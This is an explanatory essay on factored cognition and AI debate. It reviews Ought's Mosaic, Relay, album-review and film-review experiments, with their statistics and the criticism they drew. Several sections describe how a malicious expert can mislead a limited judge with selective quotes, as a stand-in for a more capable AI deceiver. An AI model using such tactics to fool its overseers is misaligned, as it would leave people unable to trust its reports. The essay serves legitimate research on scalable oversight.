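The debate takes few steps because the debaters choose where to look. A picture 200 pixels on each side has 40,000 pixels. If every claim rests on ten simpler ones and the judge follows just one of the ten each time, the judge reaches a pixel in about five steps. Workers who start from the pixels aren't told that the ears matter or which pixels belong to an ear, so they would have to propose many possible shapes and test them all. Christiano's plan allows for enormous trees, so the amount of work doesn't refute him. But his three rounds tested only whether a judge can check a claim made by someone who has already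 recognized the cat, and it is recognizing the cat that depends on having seen cats.

Wei Dai thought that even the checking would work only for categories whose differences people can state. He gave the example of two people who look alike, whose friends can reliably tell photographs of them apart but can't explain how. An honest debater might likewise know whose photograph it is and have no simpler claim to offer. A determined debater could measure both faces and report that one person's eyes are slightly farther apart. If the judge doubts that this difference matters, the debater can show that it separates ten other photographs of the two people. This would turn an unexplained skill into a rule that others can check, provided that such a rule exists and is short enough to send.

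Someone who played several rounds of the cat-and-dog game found that single pixels resolved fewer disputes than expected. Whiskers are good evidence for a cat, but one pale pixel could be a whisker or a reflection on dark fur. With a black cat, a dishonest debater could claim that a dark patch on the chest was the nose, and the debaters would agree on the colour of every pixel in the patch but disagree about what it was. In another round, the player won by pointing out that the animal had tortoiseshell colouring, which dogs don't have, but worried that a judge who knew less about animals would have had to take this on trust. Others replied that the judge could insist on exact colour values and ignore impressions. That stops a debater from lying about shades of grey, but the judge still needs to know what a nose looks like. The player was still more optimistic about debate after the games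 than before.

### Textbooks, Ramanujan and the price of experience

The judge in the picture game knows what cats are, but the worker in Stuhlmüller's textbook problem lacks even the concepts that the exercise uses. Pointers can take her to the definitions and theorems in the book, but not to what a student learns by doing the exercises in between. After forty integrals, a student tries a certain substitution on the next one before she can say why, and the book doesn't explain what she noticed.

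Yudkowsky put a harsher version to Christiano. He imagined workers who each start out knowing only arithmetic, can master algebra within a day, and stop at the end of that day. He asked whether any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about the curvature of a function. A worker can grasp a second derivative without calculus by thinking of acceleration, but Yudkowsky chose this method because he knew of no everyday comparison that would let her design anything with it. Any message short enough for her to understand would leave out the part she needed.

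Christiano replied that people would eventually reach good enough answers even if each had only a short time, and that the disagreement should be settled by experiment. But experiments may not settle it soon. In a later discussion of Ought's plans, one commentator didn't expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises without additional tricks, such as automating parts of the tree, and doubted that Ought expected it either. On this view, Ought chose tasks on which success would be impressive but failure would prove little. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it also means that small experiments can do little to support or remove Yudkowsky's doubts.

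The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan became the standard example of skill that is hard to divide into smaller tasks. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used him to explain the intuition against factored cognition. Given a hard problem, Ramanujan asked himself what kind of answer it should have, decided on a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one. Nothing in this account could go to a helper as a sub-question. Others added that mathematicians have checked most of Ramanujan's results step by step, but that the same steps might not have led anyone to find them.

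The story is less mysterious than it sounds. The problem concerns a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where the numbers on one side of house x add up to the same total as those on the other side. Adding up both sides gives 2x² = n(n + 1). Multiplying by four and adding one turns this into

```
(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1
```

This is a case of Pell's equation, and its solutions come from the continued fraction for the square root of 2. Cutting that fraction off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12 and, a few steps later, 577/408. The fraction 17/12 gives a street of 8 houses with the answer 6, since the numbers 1 to 5 and the numbers 7 and 8 both add up to 15. The fraction 577/408 gives a street of 288 houses with the answer 204.

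One participant in the debate argued that an experienced mathematician could see the connection to Pell's equation within a minute and would then immediately think of continued fractions. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out each step. So the insight breaks down into steps that a worker could follow. But the same participant attributed the speed to the hundreds or thousands of hours that such a mathematician has spent on this kind of problem. The steps can be written in a few lines, but a mathematician knows to try them first because of that experience.

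A tree of workers could make up for the missing experience by trying many approaches, so the dispute becomes about how much computation this would take. Christiano had assumed that a tree with a budget of k × N, for some modest k, would know at least as much as any computation that a tree could simulate with a budget of N. A machine that proved theorems in Ramanujan's style would be one such computation. To match it, the workers would have to find out why its hunches tend to be right. One critic argued that the computation needed for this could grow much faster than N, perhaps faster than any fixed power of N, because the workers might first have to invent new theories to explain the hunches. A possible reply was that the tree could reject whatever it can't understand within its budget. This might be enough for safety, but the tree would then give up the results that make Ramanujan impressive.

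Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, denied that intuition is a separate kind of thinking. When someone multiplies 8 by 5, the answer appears without visible steps, but nobody calls this intuition because anyone can explain it afterward by adding up eights. A mathematician who feels that a conjecture is true and finds a proof two minutes later cites the proof instead of intuition, although the proof can't be the reason she first believed it. Harth concluded that people use the word "intuition" for results they can't explain afterward. In his view, all thinking consists mostly of hidden steps, which he called primitives, and people differ in which primitives they have.

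This account removes some of the mystery around Ramanujan but raises a problem for factored cognition. A worker can't divide a primitive among helpers, because she can't see inside it. The tree must either rely on the primitives its workers already have or help them form new ones, which usually takes talent and long experience. Harth mentioned the popular figure of 10,000 hours for mastering a field, though he doubted it was literally true. That would be 40,000 workspaces of 15 minutes each, and what one worker learns in her 15 minutes doesn't build up in the next worker's head. Hiring experts gives the tree a good set of primitives to start with, but on Harth's view the tree can't add much to them.

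One commenter on Saunders's post initially expected explicit reasoning with a very large budget to beat intuition on many kinds of problem and to be easier to predict. After more thought, the commenter moved toward a middle position, believing that the tasks would be so small that the structure connecting them might be nearly incomprehensible to people.

### Remembering at the right moment

Harth also argued that a piece of work is suitable for delegation when its result is short. Someone who thinks about a chess position for an hour may learn many things that don't fit into a short report. But if she works out only whether to move her bishop to a certain square, the result may be that the move is terrible, which anyone can pass on. Harth saw learning in general as a way of hiding complexity like this, so that a person can use a result without thinking about the details behind it.

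A commenter objected that long results are no problem if combining them is simple. For example, two helpers could each return a million-digit string, and a mechanical rule could merge the strings digit by digit. Pointers work well here because nobody has to read the strings to merge them. But what someone has learned from an article is a different kind of long result, because how it combines with the next article depends on the content of both.

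Another reader of the essay raised a problem that short results don't solve. This reader pictured the mind as a huge number of small routines, most of them idle until a situation arises where they can contribute. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other knowledge comes to mind when she needs it. When she writes a file path, for example, she remembers that the two systems treat paths differently. Colleagues in a meeting also provide this kind of help. Someone who has been silent for half an hour may speak up on hearing a proposal that failed last week. In factored cognition, the reader wrote, "you show up at the meeting, present a report, and then leave."

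This is a serious objection for example-based knowledge, because much of that knowledge consists of being reminded of earlier examples. The person who read the article about the flooded town sends in her summary and leaves. An hour later, someone else finds that the freelance writer's draft introduces a character who never returns. The flood article did the same, and the editor accepted it. The person who read it would have remembered this at once, but she left it out of her summary because she had no reason to think it important.

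Harth had reached similar conclusions in a different way, and replied that a problem with factored cognition is not necessarily unsolvable. One remedy is to consult the thirty readers again after each new finding. If work on the draft produces 200 intermediate findings, this requires 6,000 short checks, which would be tedious for people but not for machines. However, the person who takes over a reader's workspace has only that reader's notes. A note can tell this person to speak up when, for example, a character disappears, but only if the reader guessed in advance what would matter.

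The workers could also open the article again. Thirty new readers would each get the draft and one accepted article, and could notice resemblances that no note mentions. They would miss anything visible only across several articles, but would have a fair chance of noticing the missing character. Each would have to read two complete texts, one of them new, which high-bandwidth oversight allows but low-bandwidth oversight does not.

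## Exploratory sessions with people, 2018 and 2019

Ought's sessions with people were far from low-bandwidth oversight, and they restricted workers in different ways. In nearly every session in Mosaic, the web app for question trees, a worker had 90 seconds and could open as many pointers as she could manage. Relay players had ten minutes each, with no cap on the notes they left or read. In the album-review experiments of 2019, a judge could read only 650 characters, but Ought reported no time limit. Time limits and character limits keep different kinds of knowledge from a worker. Someone with 90 seconds can skim a page and get an impression of its tone, while someone with 650 characters can study one paragraph for as long as she likes but never sees the rest of the page.

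### Reading comprehension at 90 seconds a workspace

The people in the seven Mosaic sessions came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI) and similar organizations. Ought counted about 50 participant-hours, including some spent discussing strategy. In the second session, the group worked on five questions, each with its own tree. A participant saw one workspace at a time, did what she could, and then moved to the next one the software assigned. Ought had first expected a human manager to assign the work, but this was too difficult, so the app's developer, Zak Miller, added a scheduler. It kept two people from working in the same workspace, spread the work evenly over the questions, and made sure that sub-questions had answers before anyone returned to the question above them.

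An SAT reading passage at that time had 500 to 750 words. Some questions concern the meaning of a word in a given line, which a worker can settle from a few sentences. Others concern the author's attitude, and to answer these, someone has to form an impression of the whole passage or combine several people's impressions of its parts. At 240 words a minute, a worker can read 360 words in 90 seconds, about half to three quarters of a passage, if she does nothing else. Ought did not report results by question type, so it is unclear whether the attitude questions were harder to divide in these sessions.

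Ought had dropped its early rule against opening too many pointers and now let people do anything Mosaic allowed. A worker could then read the passage herself instead of asking others about it, and only the time limit kept her from finishing it.

A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic. If Ought meant hours of work, that is 40 to 80 turns of 90 seconds each. Eight people working for an hour on five questions put in about 1.6 hours per question, before subtracting discussion time. So the groups were bound to run out of time on many questions, and they solved only a few. Ought believed they could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. It was also unclear how workers should use the time they had. For example, participants had not settled whether someone who couldn't make good use of her remaining budget should return it.

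Ought proposed replacing the 90-second limit with a 400-character limit, which would give a worker time to write a careful note. But 400 characters is about a tenth of an SAT passage, so it would take roughly ten workers to read the passage once, and none of them could skim the whole passage. The character limit is probably better than the time limit for a question about one word, but it may well be worse for a question about the author's attitude.

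Stuhlmüller was reluctant to conclude much from the sessions. He wrote in the Ought update that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". He felt confident that the participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably, but thought the sessions had probably not yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

### Helpers who have read everything

To save time, Ought added oracles to Mosaic. An oracle is a participant with an unlimited budget who has seen all the background material. Oracles directly answer the sub-questions that workers could obviously answer by dividing them further, because watching workers do so would teach the researchers little. Everyone else works on the sub-questions where this is less certain.

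In the magazine example, an oracle who has read all thirty accepted articles could report how many of them open with a date. Thirty helpers could clearly have made the same count. If she also said whether the freelance writer's draft would suit the editor, she would have done the whole task herself, and the session would show only that it helps to read thirty articles. A question like "Is this opening typical of the magazine?" is harder to classify. Her answer may be a single word, but it depends on hours of reading, and it isn't clear that a tree of workers could have produced it.

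Oracles can therefore hide the difficulty that a test of examples is meant to expose. To use them safely, someone has to know in advance which answers rely on a feel for the cases and which only require looking something up.

### Programming puzzles passed on every ten minutes

Participants in Mosaic had to organize their work as a tree of questions, but in Relay they could organize it however they liked, so that Ought could see what methods they came up with. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe the game in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Buck Shlegeris had the original idea, and Goldhaber built the app and ran the sessions from September to November 2018. The first player received a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, along with a shared document for notes and a code editor. Every ten minutes a new player took over the document and the code, until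 someone's program produced the right answer, which the website can check. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a puzzle alone.

By the end of 2018, Ought had counted 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, for a total of about 47 hours. (Goldhaber and Evans later gave slightly higher figures of 103 players and 48 hours.) Players had solved four of the puzzles. Each puzzle got an average of about seven attempts, or 70 minutes in total, and fifteen puzzles had fewer than five attempts. One person needs roughly 70 minutes to solve a puzzle alone, so seven people had little extra time to each work out what the others had done. The low number of solved puzzles is therefore not clear evidence of failure.

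The total also leaves out partial successes. On a puzzle called A Scoop of Blancmange, 13 attempts led to an answer that was off by only 0.00000001. On Empty Chairs, seven people made significant progress on a solution involving a lot of mathematics but didn't finish it. Players solved Prize Strings in three quick attempts, each building on the previous player's work.

Relay had no message limit, so players could leave more notes than the next player had time to absorb. One player, commenting on *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, remembered opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried and gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading the puzzle and the notes took the full ten-minute turn. Players started labelling their notes with square brackets or crossing them out so that others would know what to skip, and on some puzzles they spent whole turns tidying up.

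Some notes seemed to help, such as a restatement of the puzzle in simpler terms, so that the next player could start sooner. Another helpful kind was a list of tasks that marked which were ready to do and which someone still had to make more specific. The same player recalled making the most progress when a task was ready to pick up. On a puzzle about prime numbers, for example, the next step was to write a fast check for whether a number is prime, which takes about ten minutes and doesn't require understanding the puzzle.

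Goldhaber similarly came to think that people who divide up a problem should first decide what each part will return to whoever asked for it. He also wanted players to be able to hide details from their successors, as in an outline whose bullet points a reader can open or leave closed. Mosaic already had pointers, which are much like closed bullet points.

### Tests as examples that a successor can run

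Players also found it useful to leave tests. A test pairs an input with the output a correct program should give, so it is an example the next player can run.

Prize Strings is about a school that gives a prize to every child who is late no more than once and never absent three days in a row. The task is to count the possible attendance records over 30 days that would win the prize. The puzzle statement also gives the answer for four days, when 43 of the 81 possible records win. Anyone who inherits a program for this puzzle can run it on the four-day case and see whether it prints 43, without understanding the program or knowing why her predecessor wrote it that way.

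The longest chain in Relay suggests that a missing test can leave a bug in place for many turns. In Pandigital Step Numbers, players had to count the numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. Their program kept track of which digits had appeared so far, but one line wrongly recorded the first digit as missing. The bug was still there when the 41st and last player finished. By then the program was so large and complex that the mistake was difficult to find in ten minutes.

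A very small case would probably have shown that the program was faulty. Only one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, and a program that fails to register the 9 would find none. Any of the 41 players could have checked the program against the note "ten digits: 1", which has 13 characters. They would still have had to find the faulty line, which the player quoted above said often requires understanding both the puzzle and the code.

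The main weakness of a summary is that the sender has to know which features of the example matter. A test avoids this because the computer compares the actual output with the expected one. Articles that the magazine has accepted can test proposed rules in a similar way. For example, one accepted article whose author is the hero refutes the rule that the author is never the hero. But this only works for rules that helpers can apply reliably. If the rule is that the tone should be dry, helpers may disagree about what counts as dry, and to settle that they would need the sense of the magazine that the rule was meant to replace.

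Ought said only that tests, restatements and task lists "seemed helpful", and did not compare chains that used them with chains that didn't. The chains also differed in many other ways. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles even alone, so it was hard to tell whether a failure was due to dividing the work. Most were strangers who couldn't be sure that earlier players had left the code free of bugs, and sometimes they hadn't. Players also needed several attempts to learn to make a small contribution and leave things in good order, but the average player made fewer than three. Ought started running sessions with small teams to address these problems. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that Relay is probably less efficient than working alone when the players are inexperienced.

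### Wentworth's criticism and the replies

In August 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, published an intentionally one-sided rant against dividing problems in this way. A participant had told him that the shared documents in Relay were mostly useless, that people kept repeating work, and that progress mostly didn't accumulate. Eventually, the participant said, one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth thought that anyone with experience of a real company could have predicted this outcome.

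This second-hand account is harsher than the published one, in which the players of Prize Strings did build on each other's work. If it is true of some of the four solved puzzles, those successes are not evidence for factored cognition, because nothing useful passed between workers. Before anyone played, Rohin Shah thought it plausible that the fifth player in a chain working on a 45-minute puzzle would just read the problem and solve it without using the first four players' notes. For a harder puzzle about rearranging the digits of cubes, he predicted that ten-minute turns would slow the work down by a factor of more than 50, to over 250 hours, or 1,500 players. He would have been considerably more optimistic with 30 minutes per player.

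Wentworth argued more broadly that businesses face the same problem every day. For example, a business owner who knows little law has a rough idea of what she wants from a contract, but her lawyer doesn't know what that is. Wentworth expected that an owner who was also a legal expert would usually write a better contract than the two could together. He had seen the same thing with product designers and engineers. Companies have a lot to gain from solving this problem, but he knew of no good general method. The owner's knowledge resembles example-based knowledge because she would probably recognize a result she disliked but can't list all such results for the lawyer in advance.

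An engineer who agreed with Wentworth described designing devices in teams of ten. The members had to keep explaining things to each other until their understanding of the project largely overlapped. The best fix for a laser problem might be to change an algorithm, and only someone who knew about both would notice this. The engineer was sure that 100 people with a tenth of the time each would have failed.

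Shah replied that trees of AI workers would differ from companies. Employees often don't share their employer's goals, whereas a model could simply try to do the task. If the same model plays every worker, its designers only have to develop a method of collaboration once, while a company has to teach its method to every employee. He suspected that Relay players would have done much better if they had agreed on a method beforehand. He also pointed out that 100 rounds of iterated distillation and amplification, with two sub-questions each, would approximate an organization of 2^100 workers, which could use strategies that no company can.

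Wentworth found the argument about preparation convincing, but thought that if so much depends on it, testing it with people should be a high priority. He didn't find the argument from size persuasive, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also worried that in a very large tree, workers would pass on the most persuasive messages, whether or not they were true, even if everyone meant well.

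Wei Dai questioned how far the comparison with companies holds. Economists attribute much of the inefficiency of organizations to conflicting interests among their members, so he asked why workers who share a goal and cost nothing should still have the same problems. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

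Preparation probably matters more than shared goals for passing on examples. If the thirty readers of the magazine's articles agree beforehand to each describe the opening, the ending and the author's role, the last worker can at least compare the reports. Relay did not test this, because its players mostly improvised their methods.

### From producing answers to checking them

Relay departed from trees, but Mosaic gradually led Ought toward factored evaluation, and the oracles were an important step. Oracles could answer for whole branches of a tree, which let the other workers concentrate on the hardest branches. Ought then considered letting an adversary choose which branches to open. The adversary would win if it found a branch where dividing the work failed. Ought noted that this was already close to having a judge decide between competing experts.

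In factored generation, for example, a participant might have to list all the nouns in a sentence. In factored evaluation, she instead has to decide which of two experts' answers, "dog" or "cat", is better.

Ought had two other reasons for the switch, besides the size of the trees and the relative ease of checking. First, if experts or machine learning systems can already give good answers, and someone can judge the results, it is wasteful to rebuild their abilities from small steps. Second, demonstrations give a model examples of good work, but if the model can't copy them exactly, its training must also indicate which of its imperfect attempts are better. A judge can provide this information by choosing between two answers.

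The switch also changes who selects the message. Unlike a helper who has read one magazine article, an expert who has read all thirty can choose the two sentences that best show what the editor likes. The judge then has to rely on a selection that she can't check against the full text, made by an expert who may want to mislead her.

Stuhlmüller demonstrated the method in June 2019 with a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from ice mixed with wood pulp. The judge must decide whether the plan could have worked. One expert answers that it had fundamental flaws, and the other that it failed only because military commanders opposed it. Both answers sound plausible. The judge asks for the best argument and learns that the television show *MythBusters* built a boat from the material. She asks how strong this argument is, and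 the dispute narrows to whether the show's team doubted that the method would work at full scale. One expert then supplies a quote about the material being bulletproof. The other settles the question with a quote that the team built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier this way.

Ought took about six months to arrive at this arrangement. It works well here because the decisive fact is in a single sentence, which an expert can find and a judge can read in a few seconds.

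### What a reviewer thinks of an album

In the album-review experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album, which might not be clear from any one sentence of the review. According to Ought, the judge could ask up to six questions before choosing between two experts' answers. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge chose between their answers. That judge could ask questions too, so the process ended only when a judge chose without asking any. The experts could lie about everything except what the review said and where in it each quote came from.

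Suppose a reviewer calls an album "the most ambitious record of her career", then spends four paragraphs explaining how the ambition ruined the songs. The malicious expert can truthfully quote the first phrase as evidence of admiration. The honest expert can reply with a later sentence, such as "half of these songs needed nothing added". Nobody can lie about positions, so the judge knows that this sentence comes after the praise and will probably choose correctly.

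The case is harder if the reviewer never criticizes the album but praises it so faintly that any reader can tell he was bored. Every sentence that either expert quotes will sound friendly. The honest expert has to explain in his own words that the review as a whole is lukewarm, and the malicious expert can simply deny it. The rule against false quotes doesn't help the judge, because the evidence is the lack of enthusiasm across the whole review. With 650 characters, or about 110 words, she can't read enough to notice this herself.

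Participants and staff tried several strategies for questioning the experts:

- In Claim Validation, by Erol Can Akbaba, the judge splits each answer into separate claims. The experts give evidence for every claim and argue about whose evidence is better.
- In Malicious Credences, by Liam Donovan, the experts state how probable it is that each answer is the better one and which parts of the answers are likely to mislead. They also provide the evidence that should help the judge most.
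- Christiano and Saunders suggested always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to choose between the answers, and then following it.
- In Factored Justification, by Saunders, and the related Factored Explanation, by Mati Roy, the experts first write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format with several levels. Judges then check the two arguments.

Claim Validation suits a review that makes separate claims, such as liking the singing and disliking the lyrics. It is less useful for "politely bored", which is a single claim about the entire text. Asking for a procedure tries to get more directly at what the expert has learned from reading. The honest expert might tell the judge to count the sentences that express pleasure, and the judge could have others do the counting. But the expert must be able to turn his impression into such a rule, and the malicious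 expert will suggest a rule too. Ought considered all of these strategies promising but none sufficient on its own.

### Trees that did not finish

One tree ran for more than two months without an answer to its main question. By then it contained 42 sub-questions, and 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments. Ought called this an extreme example, but a tree can easily grow that large under the rules. If every judge asks all six questions, the first two levels contain 6 + 36 = 42 sub-questions, and the third adds 216.

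Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree on one path through the tree and concede every other point. In a tree five levels deep, this leaves five sub-questions instead of as many as 9,330. This version works well if the disagreement depends on one point, such as whether the *MythBusters* team had doubts. If the experts disagree about the tone of a whole review, the evidence is spread over many sentences, each of which is weak evidence by itself. Any single path may then lead to a sentence that fits both answers, and the experts have agreed not to discuss the others.

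Another problem was that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or picked the wrong answer by accident, and one mistake could let the malicious expert win. Ought therefore looked into giving the same task to several people and taking a vote. If each of three people is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting helps less when the same well-chosen quote misleads all three, because their errors are then not independent.

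Ought had set up the experiments as a game, hoping that people would develop good strategies for asking questions as they tried to win. They did develop some useful habits, but many of their strategies suited only the particular rules and the album reviews, and Ought wanted strategies that would also work elsewhere. It concluded that a few people, ideally with some background in probability and logic, needed to spend concentrated time on the problem. In October 2019 it acknowledged that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably on these reading questions.

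Shah summarized the update in the Alignment Newsletter. He saw distinct progress, but thought the experiments were still too exploratory for any big conclusions. He also explained that the malicious expert's extra advantages stood in for a more capable deceiver, because people may not discover the best ways to deceive a judge. These advantages make a loss by the honest expert harder to interpret, since the honest expert may have lost because quotes can't convey a reviewer's tone or because the contest was deliberately uneven.

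### Knowledge that didn't travel in the messages

In both Mosaic and the album-review experiments, participants could use what they learned in one task in another, without anyone putting it into a message. At 90 seconds per workspace, a person could visit up to 40 workspaces in an hour. In a session with five trees and fewer than a dozen people, participants were likely to see the same passage more than once. Ought's list of the scheduler's functions did not include keeping people away from passages they had already seen. Participants also talked in a group chat during the session and built up a shared document of strategies over several weeks. Ought encouraged this continuity because it wanted a stable group that would get better at dividing questions.

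The album-review experiments were much larger. According to Ought, more than 60 participants were working over 150 hours a week in total in 2019, so they put in three times as many hours in one week as all seven Mosaic sessions. Regular participants must have learned a lot about how such reviews are written. After enough games, a judge may be able to guess from one lukewarm phrase that the reviewer was disappointed. This knowledge comes from examples, but she learned it in earlier games, and the quote only reminded her of it. Some of the participants' strategies worked only for Pitchfork reviews, which suggests that they were learning this way.

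So even if judges had picked the honest answer every time, that would not have shown that short messages can carry what an expert learns by reading. To show that, researchers would have to compare experienced judges with newcomers, or test judges without the quotes. They would also need to keep the rules fixed, whereas Ought changed them often to improve the method. The sessions are better evidence about practical obstacles, since a ten-page document is of little use to someone with ten minutes, whatever the experiment's other flaws. They also produced techniques worth evaluating properly, such as tests that a successor can run.

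In autumn 2019, Ought decided that its own staff would design the strategies and try them in small stages, starting with single-layer trees. The film-review experiment it published the following January was much closer to a controlled test, because each participant judged one step of a prepared argument without seeing the review or the other steps.

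## A measured experiment: judging arguments about film reviews from short quotes

By late 2019, some of Ought's participants had worked on so many album reviews that a judge might pick the right answer from experience, without learning much from the quote. To test for this in the film-review experiment, Ought showed people claims about reviews without any quotes and asked how likely each claim was to be true. The median answer was 50% for true claims and also 50% for false ones. When people had to choose between true and false, they were right on only 20 of 51 claims, somewhat below chance. So if judges did better with quotes, the quotes must have helped, though experience may also have made the judges better at interpreting them.

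### How the experts built an argument

William Saunders ran the study with Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans, Jungwon Byun and Stuhlmüller. Each trial began with a random film review by Roger Ebert or sometimes another critic on his website. An expert read the whole review and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or that it was false, and the researchers treated the expert's verdict as the correct answer.

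The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false. The argument was a claim tree, in which subclaims in the expert's own words supported the root claim and quotes from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, rebutted each step using only quotes from it. The second expert might use a quote to suggest that the critic never said what the claim attributed to him, or that the first expert had taken a phrase out of context.

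Every tree came in three versions. At depth 0, the tree has only the root claim. At depth 1, quotes support the root claim directly. At depth 2, quotes support subclaims, which support the root claim. A depth-2 tree with three subclaims has four steps to judge, three for whether the quotes support each subclaim and one for whether the subclaims, if true, support the root claim. Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and gave a probability from 0% to 100% with a written explanation.

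At depth 1, a judge saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 characters of rebuttals, or about 35 words of each. A judge who compared a root claim with its subclaims saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals. A review might have 5,000 characters, so 200 characters would be 4% of it.

In OpenAI's version of debate, a judge usually reads the whole exchange before naming a winner. Nobody in this experiment read the whole argument, so Ought needed a rule for combining the separate judgments. The rule was to classify the root claim as false if the judges found even one step unconvincing.

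At least four people judged each step, and the researchers combined their answers into one number by taking a percentile. If four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, which is three quarters of the way from the lowest answer to the next. A step passes if this number is above some threshold. A low percentile gives more weight to the judges who doubt the step, and the 50th percentile is the median.

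### What the judges could tell

Ought built 51 trees about 51 reviews and analysed the 49 that had enough judgments at every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. Participants gave 826 judgments about bare claims, 344 about depth-1 trees and 1,552 about the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees, for a total of 2,722.

The researchers reported precision (the share of accepted claims that are true), recall (the share of true claims that are accepted), and accuracy (the share of all claims classified correctly). They cared most about precision because they thought accepting a false claim was worse than rejecting a true one. For each depth, they looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

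| | Depth 0 (claim only) | Depth 1 (quotes) | Depth 2 (subclaims and quotes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, so they seem to include the two that the analysis was meant to leave out.)

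The perfect precision at depth 0 means very little, because the method accepted only two claims, with no evidence, and both happened to be true. Two claims picked at random from the 51 would both be true almost a quarter of the time. The accuracy figures also look better than they are, because calling every claim false would score 0.51.

The results at depth 1 are more relevant to how examples are passed, because these judges had only short quotes. With the best settings, 200 characters of support were enough to establish 9 of 25 true claims, but the judges also accepted two false ones. The other 16 true claims failed, although an expert who had read the review was at least 90% sure of each.

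At depth 2, the judge of the root claim reads something like a summary, made up of subclaims in which an expert describes the review. Other judges check those subclaims against quotes. This is the closest Ought came to comparing quotations with summaries that rest on quotations. The depth-2 version accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim, but Ought wrote that its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. The comparison also favoured depth 2, because judges of root claims could read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1. Some of the extra characters were stock phrases that added no information, so the real advantage was smaller, but it still makes the lack of a clear improvement more disappointing.

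### Settings chosen after seeing the data

The researchers picked the percentiles and thresholds in the table after the results were in. They had set a threshold beforehand, based on past work, but decided the new setup was too different to use it. For depth 2, the best combination was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23%. The 1st percentile of seven or eight answers is practically the lowest. An average depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments, so the method accepted a claim only if hardly any of the 32 fell below 23%, and one very sceptical judge could make it reject a true claim.

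Other settings give much weaker results for the same judgments:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The rule in the last row uses the median judge and requires fairly strong confidence, which might seem a natural choice to someone who hadn't seen the data. It classifies 27 of the 49 trees correctly, while rejecting every claim would get 25 right.

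It is hard to say how much of the better result is due to luck. The depth-2 figures look impressive, because 11 claims drawn at random from the 49 would include at least ten true ones less than once in 500 draws. But the researchers reported the best of about 10,000 combinations of whole-number percentiles and thresholds. Many of these combinations accept almost the same claims, so the search amounts to fewer than 10,000 independent tries, though still a good deal more than one. Only a new set of trees, with the settings fixed in advance, could show how well the method works.

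Comparing the weakest steps is somewhat less sensitive to fitting, though it still depends on the choice of percentile. When Ought took the 25th percentile of the answers at each step, nine of the trees for false claims had a step below 25%, and only one of the trees for true claims did. So when several judges strongly doubted a step, the argument was usually for a false claim. The other 16 false claims had no step below 25%.

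Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, which is why the choice of percentile mattered so much. They tended to believe what they read, and the mean answer for most claims was above 50%, even when the expert knew the claim was false. Some true claims seemed obvious to everyone, but no false claim seemed obviously false to everyone. The experts were considerably surer than the judges that the false claims were false. Part of this gap may come from people using the percentage scale differently, but part probably comes from knowledge that the experts got from the whole review and that was missing from the rebuttal quotes.

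### The activists who were not in high school

To find out what went wrong, the researchers read through the misclassified depth-2 trees, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. They counted nine false positives, where the method accepted a false claim, and 12 false negatives, where it rejected a true one. (The precision they reported for this setting implies eight false positives, and they don't explain the difference.)

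One false claim, in simplified form, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotes described activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as one about "slumming brats". A judge who sees only these phrases will reasonably picture teenagers, but the critic meant immature adults in their twenties.

Ought described the problem with two probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the supporting quote and t the full text of the review. Many of the false claims had this pattern:

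```
P(S | q)    > 0.6
P(S | q, t) < 0.1
```

The quote alone makes the claim seem more likely than not, but the rest of the review makes it very unlikely. The rebutting expert has 200 characters to move the judge from the first estimate to the second. Sometimes a quote of about 300 characters would give the judge enough context, but in other cases the necessary context is scattered through the whole review, which may be 5,000 characters long.

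To lower the probability of the claim from 0.6 to 0.1, the rebuttal has to reduce the odds from 3 to 2 in favour to 1 to 9, which means dividing them by 13.5. Suppose that the review contains many small clues to the activists' ages, each of which would halve the odds. Three clues bring the probability down to 16%, and a fourth brings it to 9%. Together the four clues are strong evidence, but if each needs 80 characters to make sense on its own, they take up 320 characters, and the rebutting expert has room for only two of them.

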